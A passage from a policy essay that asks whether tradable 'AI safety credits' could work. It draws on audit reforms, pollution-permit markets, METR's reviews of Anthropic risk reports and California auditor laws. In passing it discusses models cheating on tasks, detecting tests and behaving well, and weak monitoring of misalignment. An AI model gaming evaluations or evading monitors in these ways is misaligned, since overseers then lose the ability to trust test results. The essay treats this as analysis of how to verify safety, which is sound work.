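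Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They suspect that the changes depend on one another. A randomly assigned auditor on a fixed fee could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings, and an auditor who faced back-checks but needed the factory's business would still gain from a reputation for leniency. Some false reporting also continued under the new rules. Auditors still put 39% of soot readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

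More checking was not enough by itself. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a companion report by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), describes a separate trial in which the regulator increased its own inspections from two a year to four. Inspectors found more violations, but a preliminary analysis showed no statistically significant fall in pollution.

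The carbon ratings firm Renoster has proposed a similar reform for Verra, with verifiers drawn at random from a pool and paid from a global fund. Verra replied that this would be complicated, and that an audit could cost twice as much if the verifier came from another region. The audit fee in Gujarat also nearly doubled, but the old fee hadn't covered the cost of taking the readings. For Alder's credits, an extra $100,000 for an honest audit would be worth paying if it prevented $600,000 in false credits.

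The Gujarat reform worked because someone could measure the pollution again. The factory was still running ten days after the auditor's visit, so a college could take an independent reading. Without those readings, the researchers could neither have proved that the old reports were false nor paid auditors for accuracy.

### What outsiders can see inside an AI company

Frontier developers also have a lot of control over the people who check them. Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators usually get confidential access through private contracts, and that developers can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluators publish. The group proposes four AI Assurance Levels to help readers judge how much an audit is worth.

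AAL-1 is the highest level that current audits reach. Auditors at this level rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess one particular system. At AAL-2, they see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Nobody can yet do an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. At AAL-4, auditors would be able to rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

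Safety credits would probably need at least AAL-2. A verifier can't test Alder's model to find out whether Alder had already planned 10,000 hours of monitoring work. The verifier would have to see budgets, staff records and chip allocations, and interview employees. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only a few auditors see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also want audit findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change, which can happen within days. A credit that stayed valid for years would be hard to reconcile with automatic expiry.

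To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees accounting firms. They call for urgent work on payment systems that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

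The evaluation group METR has come closest to doing such audits. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents might get out of control inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. In a May review, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR expected the company to change the public version, so an outside reviewer can evidently improve a company's argument.

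In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the company's August report. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

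If the risk was low because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic's safety work deserved little of the credit, and a registry that issued a certificate for "low risk" would be rewarding the company for something it hadn't done.

It is hard to see how anyone could back-check such a review. Anthropic built this section of its report as an argument with eight main claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that its list of possible dangers is sufficient. A second team could rerun the tests behind these claims. But it couldn't measure whether "unlikely" was the right word for the results, and would have to offer its own judgement. (The section also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, which is hardly an independent verifier.)

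METR's access has since improved. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has, along with company computers and desks. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis METR publishes.

The first results came out in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to disclose that evidence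 had been redacted and to describe it in general terms.

Better access lets the verifier see more, but a buyer of credits would still have to trust the verifier's account. Access also doesn't settle every disagreement. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to interpret it.

Access can also influence a verifier, much as money can. A group that needs a company's permission for its next audit has a reason to be gentle in this one, even if someone else pays for it. METR's blunt October review suggests that a good evaluator can resist this pressure, but a credit market would need many verifiers, and some would be motivated by profit.

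### Why a bounty can backfire

Careful checking costs more than careless checking, so a verifier on a flat fee can profit from being careless. One remedy is to pay verifiers for each problem they catch, and Renoster's proposal for Verra included a bonus for finding inflated claims. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a game-theoretic model to show how this remedy can fail. In the model, every AI company must hire a government-licensed private regulator. The regulator decides whether to invest in good detection methods, and the companies see its choice before they decide whether to cut corners.

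If a regulator is good enough to frighten companies into behaving safely, it has nobody left to catch and earns no bounty. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend what they call vigilant incentives, under which the government always pays the regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. Suppose careful checking costs 1, careless checking costs nothing and catches nobody, and the government's payment is 3. The regulator's profit would then be:

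| Regulator's choice | What companies do | Profit with a bounty | Profit with vigilant pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Behave safely | −1 | 2 |
| Careless | Cut corners | 0 | 0, if the government always finds out |

With a bounty, the regulator does better by being careless. Careful checking would pay only if companies went on misbehaving despite it. With vigilant pay, careful checking is the better choice, provided that the government often learns what the regulator missed. If it learned of only one missed problem in five, a careless regulator would keep its payment 80% of the time and earn 2.4 on average, which beats the careful regulator's 2. In this simple version, careful checking pays only if

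share of missed problems discovered > extra cost of careful checking / payment

Here the government would have to discover more than a third of them. A payment of 10 would lower that share to a tenth, but Bova and colleagues warn against overly generous payments, because regulators may then slow down companies with low-risk products.

The bonus in Gujarat was much closer to vigilant pay than to a bounty, since an auditor earned as much for an accurate report on a clean factory as on a dirty one. The researchers also learned from the back-checks how often auditors were wrong. A government could find out fairly soon if a verifier had missed problems with an AI customer-service agent, because customers would complain. But if verifiers missed flaws that might cause a disaster once in a century, the government would probably discover almost none of them before the disaster, so even very high pay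 would give a verifier little reason to look hard.

The model is heavily simplified. It has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, far more than in the real market for frontier AI, where regulators and companies would know each other well. It is more useful as a warning about bounties than as a prediction.

### California's two laws

California has begun to regulate the people who would check the claims. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom approved two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which make the state's Government Operations Agency responsible for regulating them.

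SB 813 creates a category of officially recognised auditors called independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish criteria for choosing them and procedures for suspending them, for example after a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) also requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Under one of the criteria, a verifier may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. This would stop a company from paying extra for a good report, and would seem to rule out bounties too.

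The law doesn't require any company to hire a verifier, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary. An audit counts as relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from AI, but it doesn't decide the case. An earlier version of the bill, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given certified developers some legal protection.

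AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors, but only for audits of the controls or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, auditors must join a public register before selling or carrying out such an audit. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids auditors to assess their own work or to seek a job with the company during the audit. They also can't assign anyone to the audit who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, had a major role in the work under audit. Each report must list any important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. The public can report misconduct, and auditors can't punish employees who do so.

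AB 1405 does not treat reasonable payment from the audited company as a conflict of interest in itself. The law is also weaker than earlier drafts, which would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the company. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period in both directions, but the law kept only the one for people moving from the company to the auditor.

As written, these rules resemble Gujarat's old system, which also had certified auditors and penalties for false reports, and let factories choose and pay their auditors. Gujarat even limited how long a firm could audit the same factory. Neither Californian law provides for random assignment, a central fund or back-checks, although the agency could add some further standards by regulation. The laws should make it easier to remove dishonest auditors, but an auditor who wants repeat business will still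 have a reason to please the client.

At a hearing on AB 1405, a California Chamber of Commerce representative raised a different objection, according to Citizen Portal. The representative called the bill premature because AI auditing has no objective standards yet, and warned that registering auditors without such standards would lead to audits of uneven quality. The objection has some merit, even though businesses often object to new rules, because a state can register auditors before anyone knows how to tell a good AI audit from a bad one.

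### Which claims a second verifier could test

A registry for safety credits could copy most of the Gujarat reform. Every seller would pay a flat fee into a common fund, the registry would choose the verifier by lottery, and a second laboratory would repeat a fifth of the tests. Repeat testing would work better for AI than for factories, because the laboratory could test a saved copy of the same model, whereas a factory's smoke is gone by the time the second team arrives. If a verifier reported a cheating rate of 4% and the true rate was 14%, 500 new runs would very probably give a figure between 11% and 17%, and the verifier would lose its bonus.

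Assigning auditors by lottery would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where dozens of firms did the audits. Few laboratories can test frontier models, and many of their staff come from the developers or may hope to work for them. Each laboratory would need secure access to the company, and every extra team that sees a developer's secrets increases the risk of a leak. But even a lottery among three or four laboratories would stop Alder from picking the most lenient one.

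Whether back-checks would work depends on what the certificate claims:

| Claim | What a second verifier could do |
|---|---|
| Alder's staff spent 28,000 hours on the monitor | Check the staff records and computer logs again |
| The model cheats on 4% of these tasks | Run new tasks of the same kind on the saved model |
| Alder would have spent 10,000 hours without credits | Give another opinion |
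| The monitor makes an AI catastrophe a fifth less likely | Give another opinion |

Even a repeatable test can give a misleading result if both teams make the same mistake, or if the model detects signs of a test and behaves well for both. Factories in Gujarat could do something similar because they knew when the auditor was coming and could turn on their filters that day. The colleges' unannounced visits avoided this problem, but it is harder to surprise a model that checks every task for signs of a test.

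Paying verifiers independently would improve the estimate of what Alder would have done anyway, even though nobody can measure it. Suppose the true figure is 20,000 hours and Alder deserves eight credits. Verifiers hired by Alder might tend to say 10,000 to please their client. Verifiers with no stake in the answer might be right on average, but with individual estimates ranging from 12,000 to 28,000, which would give Alder anything from 16 credits to none. Over many sellers, those errors would roughly cancel out, as long as sellers couldn't withdraw after an unfavourable estimate. The registry should therefore make sellers agree to accept the result before it draws the verifier's name.

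Paying verifiers independently can remove their reason to favour the seller, but they would still have to estimate catastrophic risk, which nobody can measure. Their estimates might be wrong even on average, because experts who rely on the same tests and theories can all be wrong in the same direction. The registry couldn't pay them for accuracy either. If one verifier thinks a monitor cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points and another thinks 0.4, no independent team can take a second measurement to see who is closer. Paying verifiers to agree would only encourage them to guess each other's answers.

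## Whether safety at one company can stand in for safety at another

Suppose an honest verifier confirms all 18 of Alder's credits. If Birch buys ten of them to meet its own obligations, the public gets safety work at Alder instead of at Birch. That exchange is fair only if the work is worth the same at both companies.

Trading saves money because it moves work to whoever can do it most cheaply. For example, a regulator might want two factories to cut 100 tonnes of emissions each, when a cut costs $20 a tonne at the first factory and $60 at the second. If each factory makes its own cuts, they spend $8,000 in total. If the first factory cuts 200 tonnes and sells half of those cuts to the second for $40 a tonne, the total cost is $4,000 and each factory is $2,000 better off. The regulator doesn't need to know which factory has the lower costs, because the factories find out when they agree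 on a price.

The public loses nothing from this trade if a tonne of emissions does the same harm wherever it comes from. Carbon dioxide nearly meets that condition. It mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from Shanghai warms the planet as much as a tonne from Chicago. But a power station that buys permits and keeps burning coal also keeps releasing soot, which its neighbours breathe.

### Two markets that worked

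The best-known successful permit market covered sulphur dioxide, a gas from coal-fired power stations that causes acid rain. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) describes how the United States set up the market under a 1990 law. It began in 1995 with the 263 most polluting generating units. From 2000, a national cap of 8.95 million tons a year covered about 3,200 units, nearly every fossil-fuel plant in the mainland United States. The government gave the plants permits, each allowing one ton of emissions, and instruments measured their emissions continuously. A company without enough permits had to pay a fine of $2,000 for each extra ton. A permit cost $273 at the government's 2004 auction, much cheaper than the fine, and nearly every company complied.

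Power stations emitted 36% less sulphur dioxide in 2004 than in 1990, although they generated 25% more electricity from coal. Schmalensee and Stavins report that the programme cost at least 15% less, and perhaps as much as 90% less, than rules telling each plant what to do would have. The range is wide because the saving depends on which rules the government would have chosen instead.

Probably about a third of the early cuts came from railway deregulation rather than trading, because deregulation had made it much cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana. In a credit scheme, this would have been a serious problem, since a third of the credits might have rewarded plants for cuts they would have made anyway. Under the cap it did little harm, because plants that switched to cheap coal had more permits to sell but the total number of permits stayed the same.

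The European Union's carbon market opened in 2005. Christoph recounts that regulators handed out too many permits, the price crashed and critics said the market had failed. Regulators then tightened the cap, and emissions from the companies it covers have now fallen by about 47%, though subsidies for wind and solar power contributed to that fall. The early mistake was easy to find and correct because anyone could compare the number of permits with the tonnes of emissions that companies had reported, and regulators could issue fewer permits later. A registry that issues too many offsets has no such total to compare them with.

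Both markets had a unit that companies could measure, a government cap, and penalties for exceeding it. The AI industry's latest joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed in September 2026. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no cap on how fast they develop AI. Companies have little reason to buy credits to meet a commitment if they face no penalty for breaking it.

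### When a ton does more harm in one place

Even in the sulphur market, the unit of trade, a ton of emissions, was an imperfect measure of harm. Congress created the market to protect forests and lakes from acid rain, but more than 95% of the benefits came from people breathing fewer fine particles, which form from sulphur dioxide in the air. The harm from a ton therefore depends heavily on how many people live downwind, yet the permits counted every ton equally.

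*The impact of trading on the costs and benefits of the Acid Rain Program* (Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2017) estimates that health damage in 2002 was $2.1 billion higher with trading than if each plant had emitted only what its own permits allowed, including permits saved from earlier years. That is 1.8% of the total damage from the plants' emissions. Plants that sold permits were more likely to be in thinly populated areas west of the Mississippi, while the buyers were mostly in the Midwest and East, so trading moved pollution closer to where more people lived.

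The same study found that the programme saved 761 generating units about $200 million that year compared with a uniform limit on their emission rates. Chan and colleagues warn against setting that saving against the $2.1 billion health figure and concluding that trading failed, because the two figures cover different groups of plants and are measured against different alternatives. They also consider $200 million a low estimate, partly because it leaves out the benefit of saving permits for later years. The health figure still shows that a market can meet its cap exactly and do extra harm by moving pollution to places where it does more damage.

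The market eventually collapsed, partly because the Clean Air Act requires each state to stop its pollution from spoiling the air in other states. In 2008 a federal appeals court threw out a tighter version of the programme because it allowed unlimited trading between states, regardless of where the pollution went. The price of a permit fell from $315 to $115 in a day. Later rules restricted trading across state lines, and by 2012 a permit sold for 56 cents.

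Economists' remedy for this problem is to make permits trade at different rates in different places. If a ton of pollution does three times as much harm near New York as in Wyoming, a plant near New York would have to hand in three Wyoming permits for each ton it emits. Scientists can estimate such ratios because they can model the wind and count the people downwind. The AI equivalent would be a ratio between the danger from Birch's models and the danger from Alder's.

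### Two labs and one catastrophe

Getting that ratio wrong can turn a safety credit into a source of risk. Suppose Lab A has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year and Lab B has a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

total risk = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)

where a and b are the two labs' risks. This comes to 5.95%. Now suppose a registry issues one credit for halving a lab's risk. Lab A earns the credit and sells it to Lab B, which uses it as permission to let its own risk double.

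| What happens | Lab A | Lab B | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 1% | 5% | 5.95% |
| A halves its risk, B doubles its own | 0.5% | 10% | 10.45% |
| B halves its risk, A doubles its own | 2% | 2.5% | 4.45% |
| A cuts half a percentage point, B adds half a point | 0.5% | 5.5% | 5.97% |

The first trade nearly doubles the total risk, even though Lab A did everything it promised and the verifier made no mistake, because Lab A removed half a percentage point of risk and Lab B added five. The same trade in the opposite direction reduces the total risk, so a market in such credits isn't always harmful. But a registry would need to know that the seller was at least twice as risky as the buyer. If both labs started at 3%, halving one risk and doubling the other would raise the total from 5.91% to 7.41%.

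Counting percentage points instead of halvings avoids almost all of the error, as the last row shows, but it requires measuring absolute risk, which nobody can do for an AI catastrophe. A registry can measure hours of research or test scores, but these have the same weakness as halvings, because an hour of safety work would look the same on a certificate whether it was done at a careful lab or a reckless one.

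The assumption of independence is a simplification. *Safety Cases* (2024) uses the same kind of formula for several AI systems working for one developer, then rejects it as naive. One reason is that a developer who catches one system attempting something catastrophic will tighten its defences against the others. Labs could learn from one another's near misses in the same way, which would lower the total risk. They could also share a blind spot. In the extreme case, Lab A would fail only when Lab B also failed, so the total risk would equal Lab B's. The trade would then raise the total from 5% to 10%, and Lab A's improvement would do nothing to offset the increase.

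### The weakest link and the best shot

In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) distinguished three ways in which separate efforts can combine to produce something everyone shares. In the ordinary case, the result is the sum of all contributions, as with cuts in carbon dioxide. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution decides the result. If several families each maintain a stretch of the sea wall around an island, the lowest stretch decides whether the island floods, and a family can't make up for a neighbour's low stretch by building its own higher. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. If ten laboratories look for a vaccine, everyone can benefit from the best vaccine.

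AI safety involves all three. Independent accidents roughly add up, which is why counting percentage points worked in the example. Misuse is closer to a weakest-link problem, because a criminal can choose which model to ask. On Gray Swan's chemical weapons test, Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards failed about four times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra's. A well-informed attacker with access to both would use Gemini, so halving OpenAI's failure rate would protect hardly anyone from that attacker. A credit for that reduction would be worth very little, and letting Google buy it instead of improving its own safeguards would be dangerous. Real attackers don't always know which model is weakest, so better safeguards at OpenAI would still have some value.

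Hirshleifer found that people neglect weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, and neglect best-shot goods more. A family that skimps on its part of the sea wall floods itself along with everyone else and can't rely on others to do its share. When only the best effort counts, each person hopes that someone else will make it. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found the same pattern in experiments, with the least free riding on weakest-link goods and the most on best-shot ones.

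The same reason probably isn't enough to make AI companies look after their own stretches of the wall. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry, but that companies will still take much less care than they should, because each can leave most of the cost of a disaster to its competitors. An AI company that skips a safety test may also take its rivals' customers, while a family that keeps its sea wall low gains little except some free time.

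Gan's model shows how strong that temptation could be. Three labs compete to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the prospects of all three, but each wants to arrive first. When they race, they take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. When a common rule holds every lab to the pace that is best for them jointly, they take 69 months and the risk is 4.1%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so most of the danger remains.

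The 75% comes from a scenario and isn't an estimate, so the size of these effects is a guess. But the model is still useful for designing credits. In the model, if the labs keep racing, raising the share of computing power that every lab spends on safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk only to 53.6%. A market that shifted safety work from one racing lab to another would achieve even less.

### Research that everyone can use

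Published safety research is the main exception. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) defines a public good as something available to all that one person can use without leaving less for others. A free monitoring program fits that definition well, while the guards at Alder's data centre protect only Alder's models.

Suppose Lab A develops a monitor that would cut any lab's risk by a fifth. If it keeps the monitor to itself, its own risk falls from 1% to 0.8% and the total falls from 5.95% to 5.76%. If it publishes the monitor and Lab B uses it too, Lab B's risk falls from 5% to 4% and the total falls to 4.77%. Publishing reduces the total about six times as much, mostly because Lab B's risk is higher to begin with. Publishing also makes it matter much less which lab does the research, so the cheapest or most skilled team can do it without making the public worse off, which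 is the kind of saving trade is supposed to make possible.

Hirshleifer's result suggests that payment would also do more good here, because good monitoring methods are close to best-shot goods, which people are most tempted to leave to somebody else. But by the same logic, paying five companies for five similar monitors would be wasteful. A registry should pay for what a new tool adds to the best one already available, so a monitor that catches 80% of sabotage would earn little if a free one already caught 79%.

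The value of published work also depends on other companies using it. Lab B might find that the monitor doesn't work with its agents or slows them down too much. A registry could hold back part of the payment until other developers had tested the tool on their own systems. That would be slow, but it would stop companies from earning credits by publishing code that nobody can run.

Even credits for published research aren't safe to use as offsets. Publishing lets the buyer use the research too, but the buyer can still add more risk than the research removes. Suppose Lab B buys the credit, adopts the monitor and lets its risk before monitoring double to 10%. The monitor brings that down to 8%. Lab A's risk is still 0.8%, so the total is 8.74%, up from the original 5.95%.

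### A market with a handful of traders

The sulphur market had thousands of generating units, and it still took time to work well. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that in 1995 and 1996 the programme cost slightly more than a uniform limit would have. Plant operators did not know one another's costs, and many switched fuels instead of relying on the new market. If a safety baseline expired every six months, AI companies might have to start learning again before the market had saved anybody money.

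The few frontier developers might trade only a few times a year, and checking each project separately would reduce trading further. Aldy and Halem compare the carbon credits that China sold with what economic models would have predicted from European permit prices, which averaged about €14 a tonne from 2008 to 2012. Even after they assumed that rules and paperwork would rule out four fifths of the possible cuts, more than 300 million tonnes a year remained, but China delivered only about 135 million. The models may have been too optimistic, but Aldy and Halem think the cost and limits of approving individual projects also held the market back.

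With so few traders, small changes in the supply of credits could cause huge swings in price. Suppose the law requires developers to hand in a total of 30 credits a year and charges $500,000 for each missing credit. If companies produce 32 credits that expire at the end of the year, sellers will compete to avoid being left with the extra two, and the price may fall close to zero. If one project fails and only 28 credits exist, buyers will pay up to $500,000 for each. A developer deciding whether to begin a two-year research project could hardly plan around such an unpredictable price.

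Sulphur permit prices were also volatile, even in a much larger market. They rose from $273 at the 2004 auction to more than $1,200 in 2005. Companies expected a tighter cap that year, and hurricanes and railway damage disrupted fuel supplies. Companies could at least save unused permits for later years. Saving safety credits is harder to justify, because the tests behind them may be out of date by then. A regulator could instead stabilise prices by promising to buy spare credits at a minimum price and letting companies pay into a research fund at a maximum price rather than buy credits. But if the price usually sat at one of those limits, the regulator would be setting it and trading would add little.

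Market power is harder to fix. Suppose Birch needs ten credits before it can release a new model, and Alder is the only company with ten to spare. Alder would earn $1.5 million by selling them at $150,000 each, but if every week of delay at Birch brings Alder $5 million in extra sales, Alder will make more by refusing. A power station in Wyoming had no such reason to refuse a buyer in Ohio, since they did not compete for the same customers. The registry could let Birch pay a fine instead of waiting, or require sellers to use an anonymous auction, though with three or four sellers everyone would probably know who was behind each bid.

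### When rivals need one another's agreement

AI companies could also break competition law by organising such a market themselves. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that US courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market, as illegal whatever their benefits. The courts judge most other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A joint promise to pause work on dangerous models is a hard case, because a court could see it as rivals agreeing to limit output.

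A market for credits could raise several of these problems. Developers that agreed on a price for credits might be fixing prices, and if they agreed to cap training, they would be limiting output. Alder also has to reveal sensitive budgets and research plans to prove what it did. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the exchange of such information between labs as a separate concern. An independent registry could keep Alder's records away from its competitors, but they might still learn something from the price and size of each trade.

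Companies have already faced a lawsuit over a much looser kind of cooperation. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Within a week, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, arguing that the companies had made an illegal deal that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). A complaint doesn't establish that the agreement was illegal, but it gives a cautious company a reason to stay out of any joint scheme.

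Amodei's essay asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some conversations about safety. AI companies have since sought a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Their suspicion is reasonable, since a few large companies that can agree on safety rules might also choose rules that smaller rivals can't afford. However, the lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes already give companies more room for joint safety work than this debate suggests.

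Felstead proposes narrower changes. An existing law gives joint research some protection from antitrust claims but excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could extend the law to cover temporary pauses in response to a specific danger, with a public process for reviewing them. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Neither change would necessarily protect a private market in credits, but clearer guidelines could make it easier for companies to test one another's models and share the results.

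A government scheme would avoid much of the legal risk. Even the subscribers who sued don't object to AI companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Congress had set the limit on sulphur pollution, so power companies could trade permits without agreeing among themselves how much to pollute.

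## What buyers could claim and what a credit would excuse

A power company that handed in sulphur permits didn't have to claim anything about itself. Companies that buy voluntary credits often want to make a public claim, and the wording of that claim determines how accurate the credits must be. A buyer making a compensation claim says it has cancelled its own harm, while one making a contribution claim says only that it paid for something useful. As Romm and colleagues explain, the second kind of buyer doesn't subtract the reduction from its own emissions.

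### Cancelling harm and paying for something useful

If Birch claimed to have cancelled the harm from its new model, the claim would be true only if

number of credits × harm prevented per credit ≥ harm the new model causes

To know whether credits outweigh a model's harm, someone would have to estimate the harm it causes and the harm they prevent in the same unit. Imagine that experts put the expected harm from Birch's model at $10 million to $500 million a year, and the harm its ten credits prevent at $5 million to $100 million. Birch may have prevented $90 million more harm than it causes, or $495 million less. But it could still truthfully say that it helped pay for a monitor that makes AI agents safer, because even the lowest estimate has the credits preventing some harm.

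A contribution claim is true as long as some of the credited work is real and additional. If only a sixth of Birch's credits were real, Birch would have overpaid but still contributed to safety work.

Compensation also requires stricter bookkeeping. Under the Paris Agreement, a country that sells a 10-million-tonne reduction as an offset must add those tonnes back to its own reported emissions, so that only the buyer counts them. If the buyer claims only to have contributed, the seller can still count the reduction. By the same rule, if Birch used ten of Alder's 18 credits as offsets, Alder could count only the other eight towards its own safety obligations. It could count all 18 if Birch claimed only to have contributed.

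Customers may not notice how much a credit achieves. Rodemeier's *Willingness to Pay for Carbon Mitigation* reports a field experiment in which an online supermarket sold more offsets when it lowered their price, but no more when it increased the amount of carbon each one covered, although consumers in a separate survey said they would pay €238 a tonne. If AI customers behave like these shoppers, a weak safety credit would appeal to them as much as a strong one.

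### What offset buyers do about their own emissions

A buyer might also do less to reduce its own harm once it can pay someone else to reduce theirs. Two early studies found that companies buying carbon credits cut their emissions more than other companies did. *Correlation or Causation?* (Lauer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), a review funded by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, concluded that neither study could show what the credits had caused. In the first, the ratings firm Sylvera looked at 102 large companies from 2013 to 2021 and found that credit buyers cut their emissions by an average of 6.2% a year, compared with 3.4% for the rest. In the second, the financial data company MSCI found a similar gap among 4,156 companies, with median cuts of 6% for buyers and 3% for the rest.

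The main problem is selection, because companies that buy credits differ from those that don't. A company whose managers care about the climate may both buy credits and cut emissions. Suppose it would have cut emissions by 8% a year without credits, but cuts them by only 6% once it can buy some. A less concerned rival buys none and cuts 3%. A researcher comparing the two would find the buyer cutting emissions twice as fast, even though the credits had slowed its cuts.

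Stolz and Probst (2025), in *The negligible role of carbon offsetting in corporate climate strategies*, compared more similar companies, studying 89 airlines, carmakers and oil and gas companies that together used about a quarter of all voluntary credits in 2022. After adjusting for revenue, industry and region, they found no significant link between the number of credits a company used and the change in its direct emissions over about five years. With such a small sample, they could have missed a modest effect. But most of these companies spent so little on credits that a large effect would be surprising. Even easyJet and Delta, the heaviest spenders for their size, spent the equivalent of only 2.7% and 1.8% of their capital investment.

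At Delta, credits probably did crowd out other climate work. In 2020 the airline committed $1 billion to ten years of climate measures, and it spent $284 million on credits over three years. If it spread the budget evenly, it had $300 million for those three years, which would leave $16 million for everything else.

A scandal provided stronger evidence that buying credits can slow a company's own emissions cuts. In January 2023, The Guardian, Die Zeit and SourceMaterial reported that most rainforest credits from Verra were worthless, and some companies stopped buying offsets. *An Autopsy of the Voluntary Carbon Market* (Panizza, Tripoli and Weder di Mauro, 2026) compared the companies that quit with those that carried on. The two groups' direct emissions had followed similar trends before the scandal, but afterwards the companies that quit cut theirs by about 19% more. Companies that reduced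 their purchases by at least 70% without stopping showed no clear difference.

Selection could explain this result too, since a company that already planned to cut its emissions might have been readier to give up credits. To address this, Panizza and colleagues looked for something that pushed companies to quit but had no other connection to their emissions. They used the mix of credits each company had bought before the scandal, because companies that relied on the types whose prices then fell most had more reason to quit. They estimated that quitting reduced direct emissions by about 60%.

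That figure is hard to believe. Among the companies that quit, median direct emissions were 38,100 tonnes, but the median credit use in 2022 was only 1,257, enough to cover about 3%. Losing such a small offset seems unlikely to make a company cut its emissions by more than half within two years. The 60% applies only to companies that the scandal pushed out, which may have been unusually responsive. Panizza and colleagues also found no significant difference in total emissions, which include those of suppliers and customers. A company can lower its direct emissions by moving work to a supplier, so the 19% may also overstate the benefit to the climate.

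In *Carbon Offsets*, Kim, Li and Wu (2026) studied which companies buy credits when they need to look greener. Sustainalytics, which rates companies on their environmental and social records, changed its method at the end of 2018, which lowered some companies' rankings. Downgraded companies that could cut their own emissions cheaply tended to do so. Those that would have found cuts expensive relied on credits instead, offsetting an additional 41% to 57% of their direct emissions. Companies whose boards didn't oversee environmental and social matters also bought more credits, but the credits weren't of higher quality.

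Downgraded companies that used low-quality offsets won back their ratings and big investors, much as companies that cut their own emissions did. About 70% of the offsets in the study cost less than $4 each, while cutting a tonne of emissions in-house cost about forty times as much as the average offset.

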